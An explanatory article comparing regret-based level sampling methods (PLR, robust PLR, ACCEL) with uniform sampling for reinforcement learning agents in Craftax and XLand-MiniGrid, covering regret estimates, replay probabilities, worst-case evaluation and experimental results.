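# Regret-based level sampling against uniform sampling in Craftax and XLand-MiniGrid

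## Levels, uniform sampling and regret-based replay

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of reinforcement learning methods that automatically choose the situations in which an agent practises. In reinforcement learning, the agent (here a neural network that controls a character or robot in a simulated world) tries actions, collects numerical rewards, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earned more. An agent that practises in only one world tends to memorise it, so researchers train on many different worlds and have to decide which ones to use and how often. The simplest method is to draw them at random. UED methods adjust the selection as the agent learns, usually based on how it did in the worlds it has already played.

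The best-known UED methods favour levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible result. Papers from 2020 to 2022 reported large gains for these methods over random sampling. From 2023 on, researchers reran them on simulators that were at least a hundred times faster. In Craftax, a survival game built for this kind of research, two of the leading methods then did no better than random sampling. This result may count against the idea itself or only against its implementation, depending on what exactly the methods compute.

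### Levels and the training loop

One such world is a *level*, a fully specified instance of an environment. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the player gathers materials, crafts tools, fights, and descends through nine floors that a program generates from a random seed. All nine floors together make up one level. In XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small puzzles set in a grid of rooms, a level is a *ruleset*, which consists of a goal and some rules for what happens when objects interact. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) drew the rulesets for their XLand-MiniGrid experiments in *No Regrets* from an existing database of three million.

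UED got its name and its formal setting from Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. In their scheme a developer supplies an environment with free parameters, for instance the positions of the walls in a maze. Θ stands for the set of all possible settings, and fixing one setting θ gives one level. The agent's behaviour is its *policy* π, a rule that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over actions. The expected return of π on level θ is

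$$V^\theta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, the expectation averages over chance, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.)

Most of this work trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the program starts many copies of the simulator, each loaded with a level, and runs the current policy in all of them for a fixed number of steps. The maze experiments of Rutherford and colleagues used 256 copies and 256 steps, which gave 65,536 steps of experience per round. PPO then estimates whether each action led to a better or worse result than expected, and makes the better-than-expected actions more likely. Once an action's probability has moved in the favoured direction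 by more than a set fraction (4% in those experiments), moving it further no longer improves the training objective. After a few passes over the data, the program discards it and starts the next round with the updated policy. The level-selection method changes only which levels are loaded into the simulator copies.

"Better than expected" needs an expectation, and that comes from a second learned function, the *value function* $V(o_t)$. Given the observation $o_t$ at step $t$, it estimates the discounted return the agent will collect from there on if it keeps following its current policy. It estimates what this agent will get, which may be a good deal less than what the level has to offer. The basic measure of surprise is the temporal-difference error,

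$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the value function predicts 0.5 now and 0.7 one step later, with no reward in between and γ = 0.99. Then δ is 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193, so the agent's prospects are better than the earlier prediction implied. To judge each action, PPO adds up these errors over the rest of the episode, giving later ones less weight. The usual estimates of regret reuse the same sums, so they take almost no extra computation.

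### Uniform sampling, regret and the guarantee

Uniform sampling, usually called domain randomization (DR) in the literature, fills the simulator copies with levels from the standard generator without regard to the agent. The draw is uniform over parameter settings or seeds, not over kinds of challenge. A generator that scatters wall blocks at random will rarely produce long corridors, whereas every Craftax level already has a lot of structure because the designers built caves, dungeons and a boss floor into the generator.

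Dennis and colleagues argued that random mazes, with their scattered wall blocks, seldom contain interesting structure and that random drawing doesn't adapt to the agent's current ability. More recently, *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) argues that uniform sampling is wasteful because many of the levels drawn contribute little to learning. Choosing the levels where the agent's return is lowest would also fail, because it would favor mazes whose goal is behind solid walls, where the agent has nothing to learn.

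Regret avoids the problem. It is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the agent gets there:

$$\text{Regret}^\theta(\pi)=\max_{\pi^*} V^\theta(\pi^*) - V^\theta(\pi)$$

with $\pi^*$ ranging over all possible policies. Take mazes that pay 1 for reaching the goal, and ignore discounting. On a walled-off maze the best return is 0 and the agent gets 0, so regret is 0. On a maze the agent always solves, regret is again 0. On a solvable maze where the agent succeeds one time in five, regret is 0.8. A level chooser that maximises regret will therefore go for levels that are both possible and unmastered. Dennis and colleagues connected this to an older debate on decisions under ignorance: uniform sampling corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, lowest-return selection to Wald's maximin rule, and regret to Savage's minimax-regret rule.

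The theoretical appeal of regret comes from treating training as a game in which the level chooser tries to maximise the agent's regret and the agent tries to maximise its return. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The agent's policy is then a *minimax regret* policy, meaning that no other policy has a smaller maximum regret over all levels.

Dennis and colleagues proved a theorem that gives one reason to want a minimax regret policy. Suppose every outcome is either a success, with a reward between $S_{min}$ and $S_{max}$, or a failure, with a reward between $F_{min}$ and $F_{max}$, and the gap $S_{min}-F_{max}$ is wider than the spread within either class. If some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then any minimax regret policy does too. A policy that fails on a solvable level has regret there of at least the gap,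 while the policy that succeeds wherever possible never has regret larger than the spread within one class. The failing policy therefore has a higher maximum regret and can't be minimax-optimal.

All of this holds at equilibrium, and nobody has shown that training reaches it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues state in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) that their results do not guarantee convergence. The argument also assumes that the chooser maximises true regret, but computing true regret requires the optimal policy for each level, which is roughly what training is meant to produce. The theorem therefore offers little more than a reason for hope when agents train on a finite budget with estimated regret.

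### PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL

The first regret-based method, PAIRED, estimated regret as the difference in return between the agent and a second agent training alongside it, while a third network learned to build levels that widened the difference. The level builder was hard to train, and the methods relevant to Craftax and XLand-MiniGrid replace it with a search through random levels.

Prioritized level replay (PLR), from Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, needs only a generator and a way to reload a level it has used before. In the form now common it keeps a buffer of a fixed number of levels and repeats this loop:

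1. Decide at random whether to replay an old level or draw a new one. The probability of replaying is the *replay rate* p, often 0.5.
2. On a draw, take a new level from the generator, let the agent play it, train on that experience, and compute a score for the level. If the score is high enough, put the level in the buffer, displacing a low-scoring one when the buffer is full.
3. On a replay, pick a level from the buffer, favouring high scores and levels that have gone unplayed for long. Let the agent play it again with its current policy, train on the new experience, and update the score.

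"Replay" here means playing the level again, without reusing the old experience. Descriptions of PLR usually follow one level at a time, but *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis on these methods, points out that the sampling and scoring typically run in parallel over a batch of levels.

PLR originally scored each level by the value function's average absolute error on it. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that this error should peak on levels at the edge of the agent's ability. If the agent always fails a level, the value function soon learns to predict failure accurately, but when the agent has just begun to solve a level, its returns keep changing and the predictions remain inaccurate. This argument concerns learning speed, and PLR was not yet connected to regret.

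Robust PLR supplied the connection, with a change that looks odd at first: in step 2 the agent plays the new level and PLR scores it, but the agent doesn't train on it. Only replayed levels change the policy. The reason is that ordinary PLR amounts to facing two level choosers, a regret maximiser with probability p and a random one with probability 1 − p. At equilibrium, Jiang and colleagues showed, the agent's worst-case regret then lies within

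$$2(B^+-B^-)(1-p)$$

of the best achievable, where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. For returns between 0 and 1 and a replay rate of 0.5, this comes to 1. Regret can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound has no force at all. At a replay rate of 0.95 it comes to 0.1. If the agent never trains on the random levels, the random chooser drops out of the game and the gap closes completely.

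At a replay rate of 0.5, robust PLR discards about half of the agent's experience, so it needs twice as many simulator steps as ordinary PLR for the same number of policy updates. At that rate, ordinary PLR spends half its training on uniformly drawn levels. It is therefore closer to uniform sampling with some replay than its name suggests, which is relevant when interpreting differences between the two versions' results.

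Both versions can only keep levels that the generator produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which extends robust PLR by editing existing levels to make new ones. After training on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall block or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without training on it, and the level enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough. Later rounds can edit these levels again, so complexity accumulates. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms.

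The method assumes that regret varies smoothly, so that a level a few edits away from a high-regret level probably has high regret too. This could fail, for example, if a single block seals off the goal. The method also needs direct access to the contents of a level, which Craftax provides because its simulator exposes the whole game state as one object. Implementations differ in which levels they train on, and this matters for comparisons. Rutherford and colleagues' ordinary ACCEL trains on random, edited and replayed levels. They treat the version that trains only on replayed levels as a separate "robust" variant, which uses three times as many simulator steps.

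The original papers reported large advantages over uniform sampling. On Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games, Jiang and colleagues reported that PLR raised test returns by 28% in the easy setting and 35% in the hard one. The robust PLR paper reported further gains on unseen mazes and on copies of Formula One tracks. Parker-Holder and colleagues reported that ACCEL solved 53% of a set of very large mazes and robust PLR solved 25%, while agents trained with uniform sampling failed on them.

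### Estimating regret: PVL and MaxMC

Since true regret is out of reach, robust PLR and ACCEL put an estimate in its place, computed from the agent's own value function. Jiang and colleagues proposed the two estimates now in general use. *Positive value loss* (PVL) is

$$\text{PVL}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\;0\Big).$$

$T$ is the length of the episode, $t$ runs over its steps, and $k$ runs from step $t$ to the end. $\delta_k$ is the temporal-difference error at step $k$, and γ is the discount factor. λ is a number between 0 and 1 (0.95 in many of these experiments) that sets how quickly the weight on later errors shrinks. The inner sum measures how much better the rest of the episode went than the value function predicted at step $t$. If it went worse, the maximum sets that step's value to 0. PVL is the average of these values over the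 episode.

*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) is simpler:

$$\text{MaxMC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{max}-V(o_t)\big).$$

$R_{max}$ is the highest return the agent has obtained on this level so far in training, and $V(o_t)$ is, as before, the value function's prediction at step $t$. They serve as estimates of the optimal return and the agent's current performance, respectively. With dense rewards, which arrive throughout the episode, Jiang and colleagues used only the prediction at the start, which gives $R_{max}-V(o_0)$.

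A three-step episode shows how PVL and MaxMC differ. The level gives a reward of 1 at the end for success, the value function predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at the three steps, and γ and λ are 1, so the inner sum in PVL is the actual return minus the prediction. If the agent succeeds, the inner sums are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and both PVL and MaxMC average to 0.5. If it fails with the same predictions, every inner sum is negative and PVL is 0. MaxMC stays at 0.5 if the agent has solved the level before. If it has never solved the level, $R_{max}$ is 0 and MaxMC is not positive, even when the level is solvable and its true regret is 1. Both estimates depend on the rewards the agent has collected and on how good its predictions are, and Rutherford and colleagues found them inaccurate in practice.

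### From scores to replay probabilities

Once every level in the buffer has a score, PLR has to turn scores into probabilities. The usual method ignores how large the scores are and looks only at their order. For level $i$ with score $S_i$,

$$P_S(i)=\frac{(1/\text{rank}(S_i))^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}(S_j))^{1/\beta}}$$

where the highest score has rank 1, $j$ runs over all levels in the buffer, and β is a *temperature*. With four levels and β = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. They add up to 25/12, and dividing by that gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12.

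Scores go out of date, though. A level that was hard 10,000 episodes ago may be trivial by now, and its score won't change until the agent plays it again. PLR therefore mixes in a second distribution based on staleness,

$$P_C(i)=\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)},\qquad P_{replay}=(1-\rho)\,P_S+\rho\,P_C$$

where $c$ is the number of episodes so far, $C_i$ is the episode at which the agent last played level $i$, and ρ is the weight on staleness. Suppose the agent last played the four levels 10, 20, 30 and 40 episodes ago, the top-ranked one most recently, and set ρ to 0.3:

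| Rank by score | From score alone | Episodes since last play | From staleness alone | Mixed, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.202 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.204 |

The top level loses about a quarter of its share, and the lowest-scoring level gets a slightly larger share than the third because it has gone longest without being sampled. On Procgen, Jiang and colleagues saw gains only when both score and staleness had some weight.

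The temperature matters at least as much. At β = 0.1, the setting they preferred on Procgen, the first of the same four levels gets a score-based probability of about 0.999 and the others get almost none, so staleness provides almost all of the variety. Real buffers also hold far more than four levels. Rutherford and colleagues used 40,000 for XLand-MiniGrid, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.3, and with those settings the top 1% of levels by rank receive about 59% of the score-based probability. If the scores rank the wrong levels highest, a large part of training goes to those levels.

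### Measuring worst-case success

Most of the early papers tested their agents on a few dozen or fewer hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues object that such levels are arbitrary, and that performance on them doesn't test the central claim of regret-based training, that the agent copes with the worst levels it could reasonably meet. They propose measuring worst-case success instead, using *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a term from finance. Here it means the average success rate on the α% of solvable sampled levels where the agent does worst.

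The procedure samples 10,000 levels at random, keeping only solvable ones, and runs the agent for 10 episodes on each. It then runs the agent again on the α% of levels with the lowest success rates and reports the average success from this second run. Each agent faces its own worst levels, so the sets may be quite different for two methods. At α = 100, the measure is the ordinary average.

For example, with ten levels and α = 20, the first run might give success rates of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. The overall mean is 0.8, and the worst two levels average 0.35. The agent plays those two again and succeeds at rates of 0.5 and 0.4, so the reported CVaR is their mean, 0.45.

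The second run is needed because selecting the levels with the lowest results also selects levels where the agent was unlucky. If an agent succeeds exactly 90% of the time on each of the 10,000 levels, about 1.3% of levels will still show six or fewer successes in 10 episodes by chance. The worst 1% would then average just under 0.6, and the agent would seem to have a serious weakness that doesn't exist. New episodes on the same levels would bring the average back to about 0.9.

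### What JAX changes

Until about 2023, UED experiments ran the simulator on processors (CPUs) and the neural networks on a graphics processor (GPU), passing data between them at every step. *minimax* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) reports that such experiments often took several weeks. JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs and similar accelerators, lets researchers write the simulator as accelerator code too. The simulator and learner then run on one chip without these transfers, and thousands of levels advance in lockstep. By compiling the whole training loop this way, *minimax* achieved speed-ups of more than 120 times over earlier implementations. *JaxUED* (2024), a library of nearly single-file versions of the same algorithms, lists training times of 1.0 to 1.7 hours.

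For Craftax, Matthews and colleagues ran up to 4,096 copies of the game in parallel and completed a billion steps in about an hour on a single consumer GPU. A human player, at roughly five steps a second, would need more than six years of continuous play to take as many. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) likewise reports that accelerator-based simulators allow experiments on orders of magnitude more samples than before. The main restriction is that someone must first write the environment in JAX, and fairly few such environments exist so far.

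Fast environment steps weaken the old objection to uniform sampling, which is that it wastes experience. They also help the replay methods robust PLR and ACCEL, which play many levels without training on them. Rutherford and colleagues found that extra rollouts generally took much less time than updating the network. This also makes it practical to choose levels without a value function, as the learnability methods do, by playing thousands of new levels and counting how often the agent succeeds.

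## What happened in Craftax

Most early UED experiments used small mazes, a two-legged walker or a racing track. Matthews and colleagues considered these too simple to show whether the methods would work in a more complex setting, and proposed Craftax as a harder test. They also compared five regret-based variants with uniform sampling. One variant beat uniform sampling, three roughly matched it, and one did worse.

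### The game and its rewards

Craftax is based on Crafter, an older research game that resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft and has 22 achievements, such as defeating a zombie or collecting a diamond. Matthews and colleagues first rewrote Crafter in JAX, but PPO then earned about 90% of the maximum reward in 51 minutes, which left little room for better methods to score higher. So they extended Crafter into a much longer game, Craftax.

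Craftax keeps Crafter's grassland, forests, lakes and mountains as its top floor, the *overworld*, and adds eight floors underneath: dungeons, gnomish mines, sewers, vaults, troll mines, a fire realm, an ice realm and a graveyard. In the graveyard, the player has to beat waves of every enemy in the game. Ladders connect neighbouring floors. Each level has a new layout for all nine floors, but their order and themes stay the same, so two random levels differ more in layout than in the skills they require.

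At each step the agent receives 8,268 numbers, which describe the 9 × 11 tiles around the player and the player's health, inventory and other attributes. It then picks one of 43 actions. Many actions have preconditions, and picking one too early (such as making an iron pickaxe without iron) wastes the step. The deeper floors need new techniques. In the fire realm, for example, the player needs magic or an enchanted sword to defeat the fire elementals. One of the game's developers, with unlimited time to think before each move, still needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in one run for the first time.

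The agent earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement in an episode. Harder achievements pay more:

| Category | Achievements | Reward each | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 25 | 1 | 25 | collect wood, make a stone pickaxe, collect a diamond |
| Intermediate | 18 | 3 | 54 | enter the dungeon, enter the gnomish mines, open a chest |
| Advanced | 15 | 5 | 75 | enter the sewers, learn the fireball spell |
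| Very advanced | 9 | 8 | 72 | enter the fire realm, defeat the necromancer |

The maximum reward is 226, which requires all 67 achievements on Matthews and colleagues' list, although they give the number as 65. The agent also loses 0.1 for each point of health lost to damage and gains 0.1 for each point recovered. In early trials, every achievement gave a reward of 1. Agents that went down into the dungeon usually died quickly, so they learned to stay out of it. Matthews and colleagues therefore raised the rewards for harder achievements to make the descent worthwhile.

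### How far the agents got

The upper three categories account for almost nine tenths of the available reward, and the 2024 agents earned very little of that share. On the scoreboard that Matthews and colleagues maintain, plain PPO gets 11.9% of the maximum after a billion steps, or about 27 points. PPO with a recurrent network, which gives the agent a memory of earlier steps, gets 15.3%, or about 35 points. An agent that completed all the basic achievements and nothing else would score 25.

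The agents mastered most of the basic achievements, skipped a few, and made up some of the lost reward by entering the dungeon. The recurrent agent went there most often. Its success rate at defeating zombies fell during training, because zombies live only in the overworld and the agent was giving up small rewards there for larger ones underground. Hardly any agents reached the gnomish mines, two floors below the surface. *The Craftax Benchmark* reports that none completed any achievements in the two hardest categories.

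Matthews and colleagues trained the recurrent agent for ten billion steps, but its reward barely improved. They also tried three exploration methods that give the agent a bonus for encountering unfamiliar situations, and none raised the reward. Other groups have since posted higher results on the scoreboard, up to 19.5% of the maximum, which Matthews and colleagues have not verified.

The UED comparison therefore covered only about the first eighth of the game, measured by reward. We can't infer from it how the methods would rank for an agent that could survive in the troll mines.

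### How the experiment worked

Matthews and colleagues tested uniform sampling, ordinary PLR, robust PLR, and ACCEL with three ways of editing levels. They ran each method with 10 random seeds, for one billion simulator steps per run, spread over 1,024 parallel copies of the game. They then tested the final agents on a fixed set of 20 levels from the normal generator and averaged the rewards.

The experiment uses *JaxUED*, whose repository has a single script that runs uniform sampling, PLR and ACCEL in Craftax, so the methods share most of their code. This avoids a common problem in such comparisons, where a new method and its baseline come from different codebases and differ in many small ways.

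The PPO settings came from an earlier search, to which Matthews and colleagues added a choice between two learning rates. For both versions of PLR they then searched over:

- a temperature of 0.3 or 1.0
- a replay rate of 0.5 or 0.8
- MaxMC or PVL as the score
- rank-based sampling, or a rule that favours only the top 32 or top 256 levels

The chosen settings were MaxMC scoring, rank-based sampling with a temperature of 1.0, a staleness weight of 0.3, and a buffer of 4,000 levels. The replay rate was 0.5 for ordinary PLR and 0.8 for robust PLR. The 40 highest-scoring levels in a full buffer receive about 48% of the score-based probability, so the replayed levels were far from a uniform sample of the buffer.

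Matthews and colleagues reused the best PLR settings for the three ACCEL variants and tuned only the number of edits. Because ordinary PLR had done better than robust PLR, they also let ACCEL train on newly drawn levels. It trained on edited levels only when it replayed them from the buffer. This version is therefore between the original ACCEL and the ordinary version of Rutherford and colleagues.

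PLR got more tuning than uniform sampling, which has no buffer or score to adjust, so a lack of tuning is unlikely to explain why robust PLR only tied with uniform sampling. It is a slightly more plausible explanation for ACCEL's result, since settings that suit PLR may not suit a method that edits levels.

The equal budget of simulator steps put some methods at a disadvantage, because it included steps on levels that the agent played only for scoring. At a replay rate of 0.8, robust PLR trains on about 80% of its steps. At a replay rate of 0.5, ACCEL trains on about two thirds, because it plays edited levels after each replay without training on them. Uniform sampling and ordinary PLR train on all of their steps.

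### Scoring long episodes

Craftax episodes are long enough to cause a practical problem for standard UED code. In that code, the agent plays a level for one long stretch, which the program uses both to update the policy and to score the level. This works well in mazes, where an episode lasts a few hundred steps at most, but a Craftax episode can last for thousands. If the stretch covers the whole episode, the agent seldom gets an update, and if it is shorter, the score covers only the opening moves.

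Matthews and colleagues separated policy updates from level scoring. The agent plays for 64 steps, called an *inner rollout*, and then PPO updates the policy if the method trains on that level. The next inner rollout starts where the last one ended. After 64 inner rollouts, or 4,096 steps, the program scores the level using all of those steps and chooses new levels.

One inner rollout across 1,024 copies of the game produces 65,536 steps, and one full round produces about 4.2 million. A budget of a billion steps allows about 15,000 policy updates under uniform sampling or ordinary PLR, but only about 238 rounds of choosing levels. If each copy holds one level per round, ordinary PLR draws about 122,000 new levels during training and can keep at most 4,000 of them at a time.

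When the agent trains on a level, its policy changes up to 64 times before the program computes the score, so the score mixes results from slightly older and newer versions of the agent. Matthews and colleagues found that this didn't hurt performance much. They also cut episodes off at 4,096 steps. That is too few to finish the game, which usually takes tens of thousands, but their agents rarely lasted long enough for the limit to matter.

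### Three ways to edit a world

Matthews and colleagues tried three kinds of edit for ACCEL, all of which change only the overworld and leave the eight lower floors unchanged.

The *noise* edit changes the terrain generator's inputs. Craftax uses Perlin noise, which places random directions on a coarse grid and blends between them to produce a smooth surface. The surface's height helps determine where lakes, grassland and mountains go. The edit adds a random number to the angle of each direction, which reshapes the landscape but keeps the world believable.

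The *swap* edit exchanges two random tiles. One must come from the central 16 × 16 area, near the player's starting point, because a change in a distant corner would probably not affect the episode. There are no other restrictions, so a diamond from deep in a mountain can end up in a meadow.

The *restricted swap* edit only swaps related tile types, such as stone with ore or grass with trees. The resulting worlds look more natural, but they can still have unusually rich deposits near the start.

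After trying 10, 100 and 200 changes per edit, Matthews and colleagues chose 10 for swap, 200 for restricted swap and 100 for noise.

ACCEL's edits never change the dungeon, so they can affect only how quickly the agent gets there and what equipment it has when it arrives. Most of the rewards the agents had yet to earn were underground, so the edits gave ACCEL little control over the part of the game where progress had stalled. PLR can't edit levels, but it chooses among complete ones, including their lower floors.

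### The ranking

Matthews and colleagues reported the following order on the 20 test levels. The shares in the third column follow from the replay rates above.

| Method | Levels it trains on | Share of steps used for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PLR | new and replayed | 100% | best |
| Uniform sampling | new | 100% | baseline |
| Robust PLR | replayed | about 80% | about level with uniform sampling |
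| ACCEL, restricted swap | new and replayed | about 67% | about level with uniform sampling |
| ACCEL, noise | new and replayed | about 67% | about level with uniform sampling |
| ACCEL, swap | new and replayed | about 67% | worst |

Only ordinary PLR significantly outperformed uniform sampling, according to Matthews and colleagues. They describe robust PLR as slightly ahead of uniform sampling but group it with the methods that performed roughly the same. The paper charts mean rewards with standard errors but doesn't print the values, so the exact size of PLR's lead is hard to state. But plain PPO on freshly generated levels is equivalent to uniform sampling, and its 27 points on the scoreboard give a rough idea of the scale.

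Only some of the regret-based methods failed in Craftax. Ordinary PLR, which ranked levels by an estimate of regret called MaxMC, outperformed uniform sampling. Robust PLR and ACCEL, the later and supposedly better versions, did not.

Ordinary PLR beat robust PLR in Craftax, even though robust PLR has the stronger theoretical guarantee. Jiang and colleagues had found the reverse in mazes. Matthews and colleagues suspect that random Craftax levels are good enough to train on, and that testing on levels from the same generator helped uniform sampling.

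Ordinary PLR differs from uniform sampling both in replaying levels and in choosing those levels mostly by score. The experiment had no version that replayed levels from the buffer at random, so we can't tell how much of ordinary PLR's advantage came from choosing high-regret levels and how much came from playing any level more than once.

I would also be careful about how far the order generalises to other settings.

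Twenty levels is a small test set for a game as varied as Craftax. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reran the comparison with different score functions, and ordinary PLR averaged 25.4 points to uniform sampling's 27.7, so PLR's lead in the original comparison may depend on the settings. In the rerun, uniform sampling's average ranged from 19 points on the hardest of 20 levels to 34 on the easiest.

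Bugs in the game are a smaller concern. Versions of Craftax before 1.7.0 sometimes placed off-screen creatures in the agent's view, and in versions before 1.5.0 the first sapling the player planted might never ripen. All six methods trained on the same game, so there is no obvious reason these errors would have favoured one of them.

### Replayed levels and normal levels

If regret-based sampling fills the buffer with unusual levels, the agent may get better at those but not at ordinary ones. To check for this, Matthews and colleagues recorded the agents' success separately on replayed levels and on new levels from the normal generator.

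The difference between replayed and normal levels was largest for ACCEL with unrestricted swaps. Its agents collected diamonds in more than 30% of replayed episodes, but in only 7% of episodes on normal levels. To mine a diamond, the player first needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal and iron. A few swaps can move the scarce materials close to the starting point and make this process much shorter, and Matthews and colleagues suggest that this may have made the edited levels easier. These agents came last on the test levels, so what they learned on the replayed levels evidently didn't transfer very well.

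MaxMC can lead a method that looks for high regret to collect easy levels. Suppose there is no discounting and the value function predicts 27 points at the start of a level. On a normal level the agent's best result is 27, so the score is 27 − 27 = 0. If an edit then puts iron and a diamond next to the player and the agent gets 30 points, the score rises to 30 − 27 = 3. The edited level moves up the ranking and the agent replays it more often, at least until the value function learns to predict the extra reward. If a perfect player could earn all 226 points on both levels, the true regret would be 199 on the normal level and 196 on the edited one, so MaxMC would have ranked them in the wrong order.

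Restricted swaps had a similar but milder effect. Agents reached the gnomish mines in about 1% of replayed episodes and almost never on normal levels. The edits don't change anything underground, so the likely cause is a better start in the overworld. Both swap-based versions also earned significantly higher returns on replayed levels than on normal ones.

For ordinary PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL with noise edits, episodes lasted about as long on replayed levels as on normal ones, but episode length is only a rough measure of similarity. In Matthews and colleagues' printed examples, the methods that select levels tended to favour worlds with resources near the player's starting point, even without edits. The worlds PLR chose still looked like ones the generator would normally produce, whereas unrestricted swaps created landscapes that the agent would never meet in the test.

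## What happened in XLand-MiniGrid

In XLand-MiniGrid, the map stays small and the task changes between levels, whereas every Craftax level has the same long task on a different map. The XLand-MiniGrid tasks also vary a lot in difficulty, which should make level selection more useful. The evidence is limited, though. Rutherford and colleagues compared PLR with uniform sampling but did not say in their paper which did better.

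### Hidden rules and repeated attempts

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) introduced *XLand-MiniGrid* for research on *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent to work out unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts. PPO adjusts the network's weights slowly over the whole of training, but within a single task the agent has to rely on the memory of its recurrent network, which carries over from one attempt to the next.

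The agent moves through a grid of rooms and sees only nearby tiles. It has six actions: move forward, turn left, turn right, pick up, put down, and toggle (which opens doors, for example). It can carry one object at a time. Objects come in up to seven shapes and ten colours.

A ruleset's goal is a condition, such as two particular objects lying on neighbouring tiles. A rule changes objects when its own condition holds. The agent sees neither the goal nor the rules. *XLand-100B* (2024), which presents a large dataset for training agents of this kind, describes the benchmark's rewards as sparse, meaning that the agent gets little indication of progress before it reaches the goal.

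Nikulin and colleagues illustrate this with a small ruleset:

- **Goal:** the red circle is next to the green circle.
- **Useful rule:** a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns into a red circle, and the square disappears.
- **Distractor rule:** a purple square next to a yellow circle triggers a change that makes the goal unreachable.

There is no red circle on the grid at the start. The agent has to carry the pyramid to the purple square, pick up the red circle that appears, and put it down next to the green one. If on its first attempt it instead puts the purple square next to the yellow circle, the square disappears, and the agent can't make a red circle because there is only one of each object. On the next attempt, the original objects are back in new positions and the rules are the same, so an agent that remembers what happened can avoid the mistake.

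The program that generates rulesets works backwards. It picks a goal, then rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then rules that produce the objects those rules need. This means there is always a chain of steps to the goal, unlike in a randomly generated maze, where walls may seal off the goal. The hardest of the four standard settings, "high", can have three layers of rules below the goal, with up to 2, 4 and 8 rules, plus up to four distractor rules, for a maximum of 18. The program also cuts off branches at random, so the high setting still includes much simpler tasks.

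An attempt can last at most three times as many steps as the grid has tiles, or 507 steps on a 13 × 13 grid. Nikulin and colleagues chose this limit to stop agents from solving every task by trial and error without using memory.

| | Craftax | XLand-MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| What changes between levels | layout of nine floors | goal, objects and rules |
| What the agent has to achieve | the same achievements every time | a different, hidden goal |
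| Rewards | throughout the episode | sparse |
| Actions | 43 | 6 |
| Longest attempt in the UED experiments | 4,096 steps | 507 steps |
| Steps on a level before the program chooses again | 4,096 | 4,096 |

The last row comes from the training settings used by Matthews and colleagues and by Rutherford and colleagues. In XLand-MiniGrid, the agent gets at least eight attempts at the same ruleset in 4,096 steps, and more if it finishes early.

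The tasks are hard for current methods despite the small grid. Nikulin and colleagues trained a recurrent PPO agent for a trillion steps on one million high rulesets, which took three days on eight data-centre GPUs, and it still performed well below optimal. They advise against comparing methods by average score, because easy tasks dominate the average. They prefer the 20th percentile, the score that an agent reaches or exceeds on 80% of tasks.

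### The 2024 comparison

Rutherford and colleagues used the high set with three million rulesets, on a 13 × 13 grid with four rooms. They compared uniform sampling, PLR and their own method, SFL, using five random seeds for each. Their standard settings give about ten billion simulator steps per run, spread over 8,192 copies of the environment. That is a hundredth of the trillion-step run, so the agents were probably far from mastering the harder rulesets.

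They left out ACCEL, so the XLand-MiniGrid results are not evidence for or against it. They considered it inapplicable because the rulesets come from a precomputed database. The simulator would allow editing, since it stores each ruleset as arrays of numbers and accepts custom ones. But a random change to one rule could easily break the chain that leads to the goal, so an editor for ACCEL would have to repair the chain or reject the broken rulesets.

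For PPO, Rutherford and colleagues used the defaults that Nikulin and colleagues supply. For PLR they searched over:

- a replay rate of 0.5 or 0.95
- a buffer of 20,000 or 40,000 rulesets
- sampling by rank, or only from the top-scoring rulesets
- a temperature of 0.3 or 1.0
- MaxMC or PVL as the score

This makes 32 combinations, and they ran the search with a single seed. They chose a replay rate of 0.95, the larger buffer, rank-based sampling, a temperature of 1.0 and MaxMC. With one run per combination, chance can easily determine which of several similarly good combinations scores highest. Uniform sampling has none of these settings, but PLR may not have had its best ones in the final comparison.

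The settings also determine how much the two methods' training differed. If the program loads a ruleset into each of the 8,192 copies every 4,096 steps, uniform sampling makes about 2.4 million draws from the database during training. PLR makes only about 122,000, because it draws new rulesets in about one round in 20. Its buffer had room for about one in three of these, compared with about one in 30 in Craftax.

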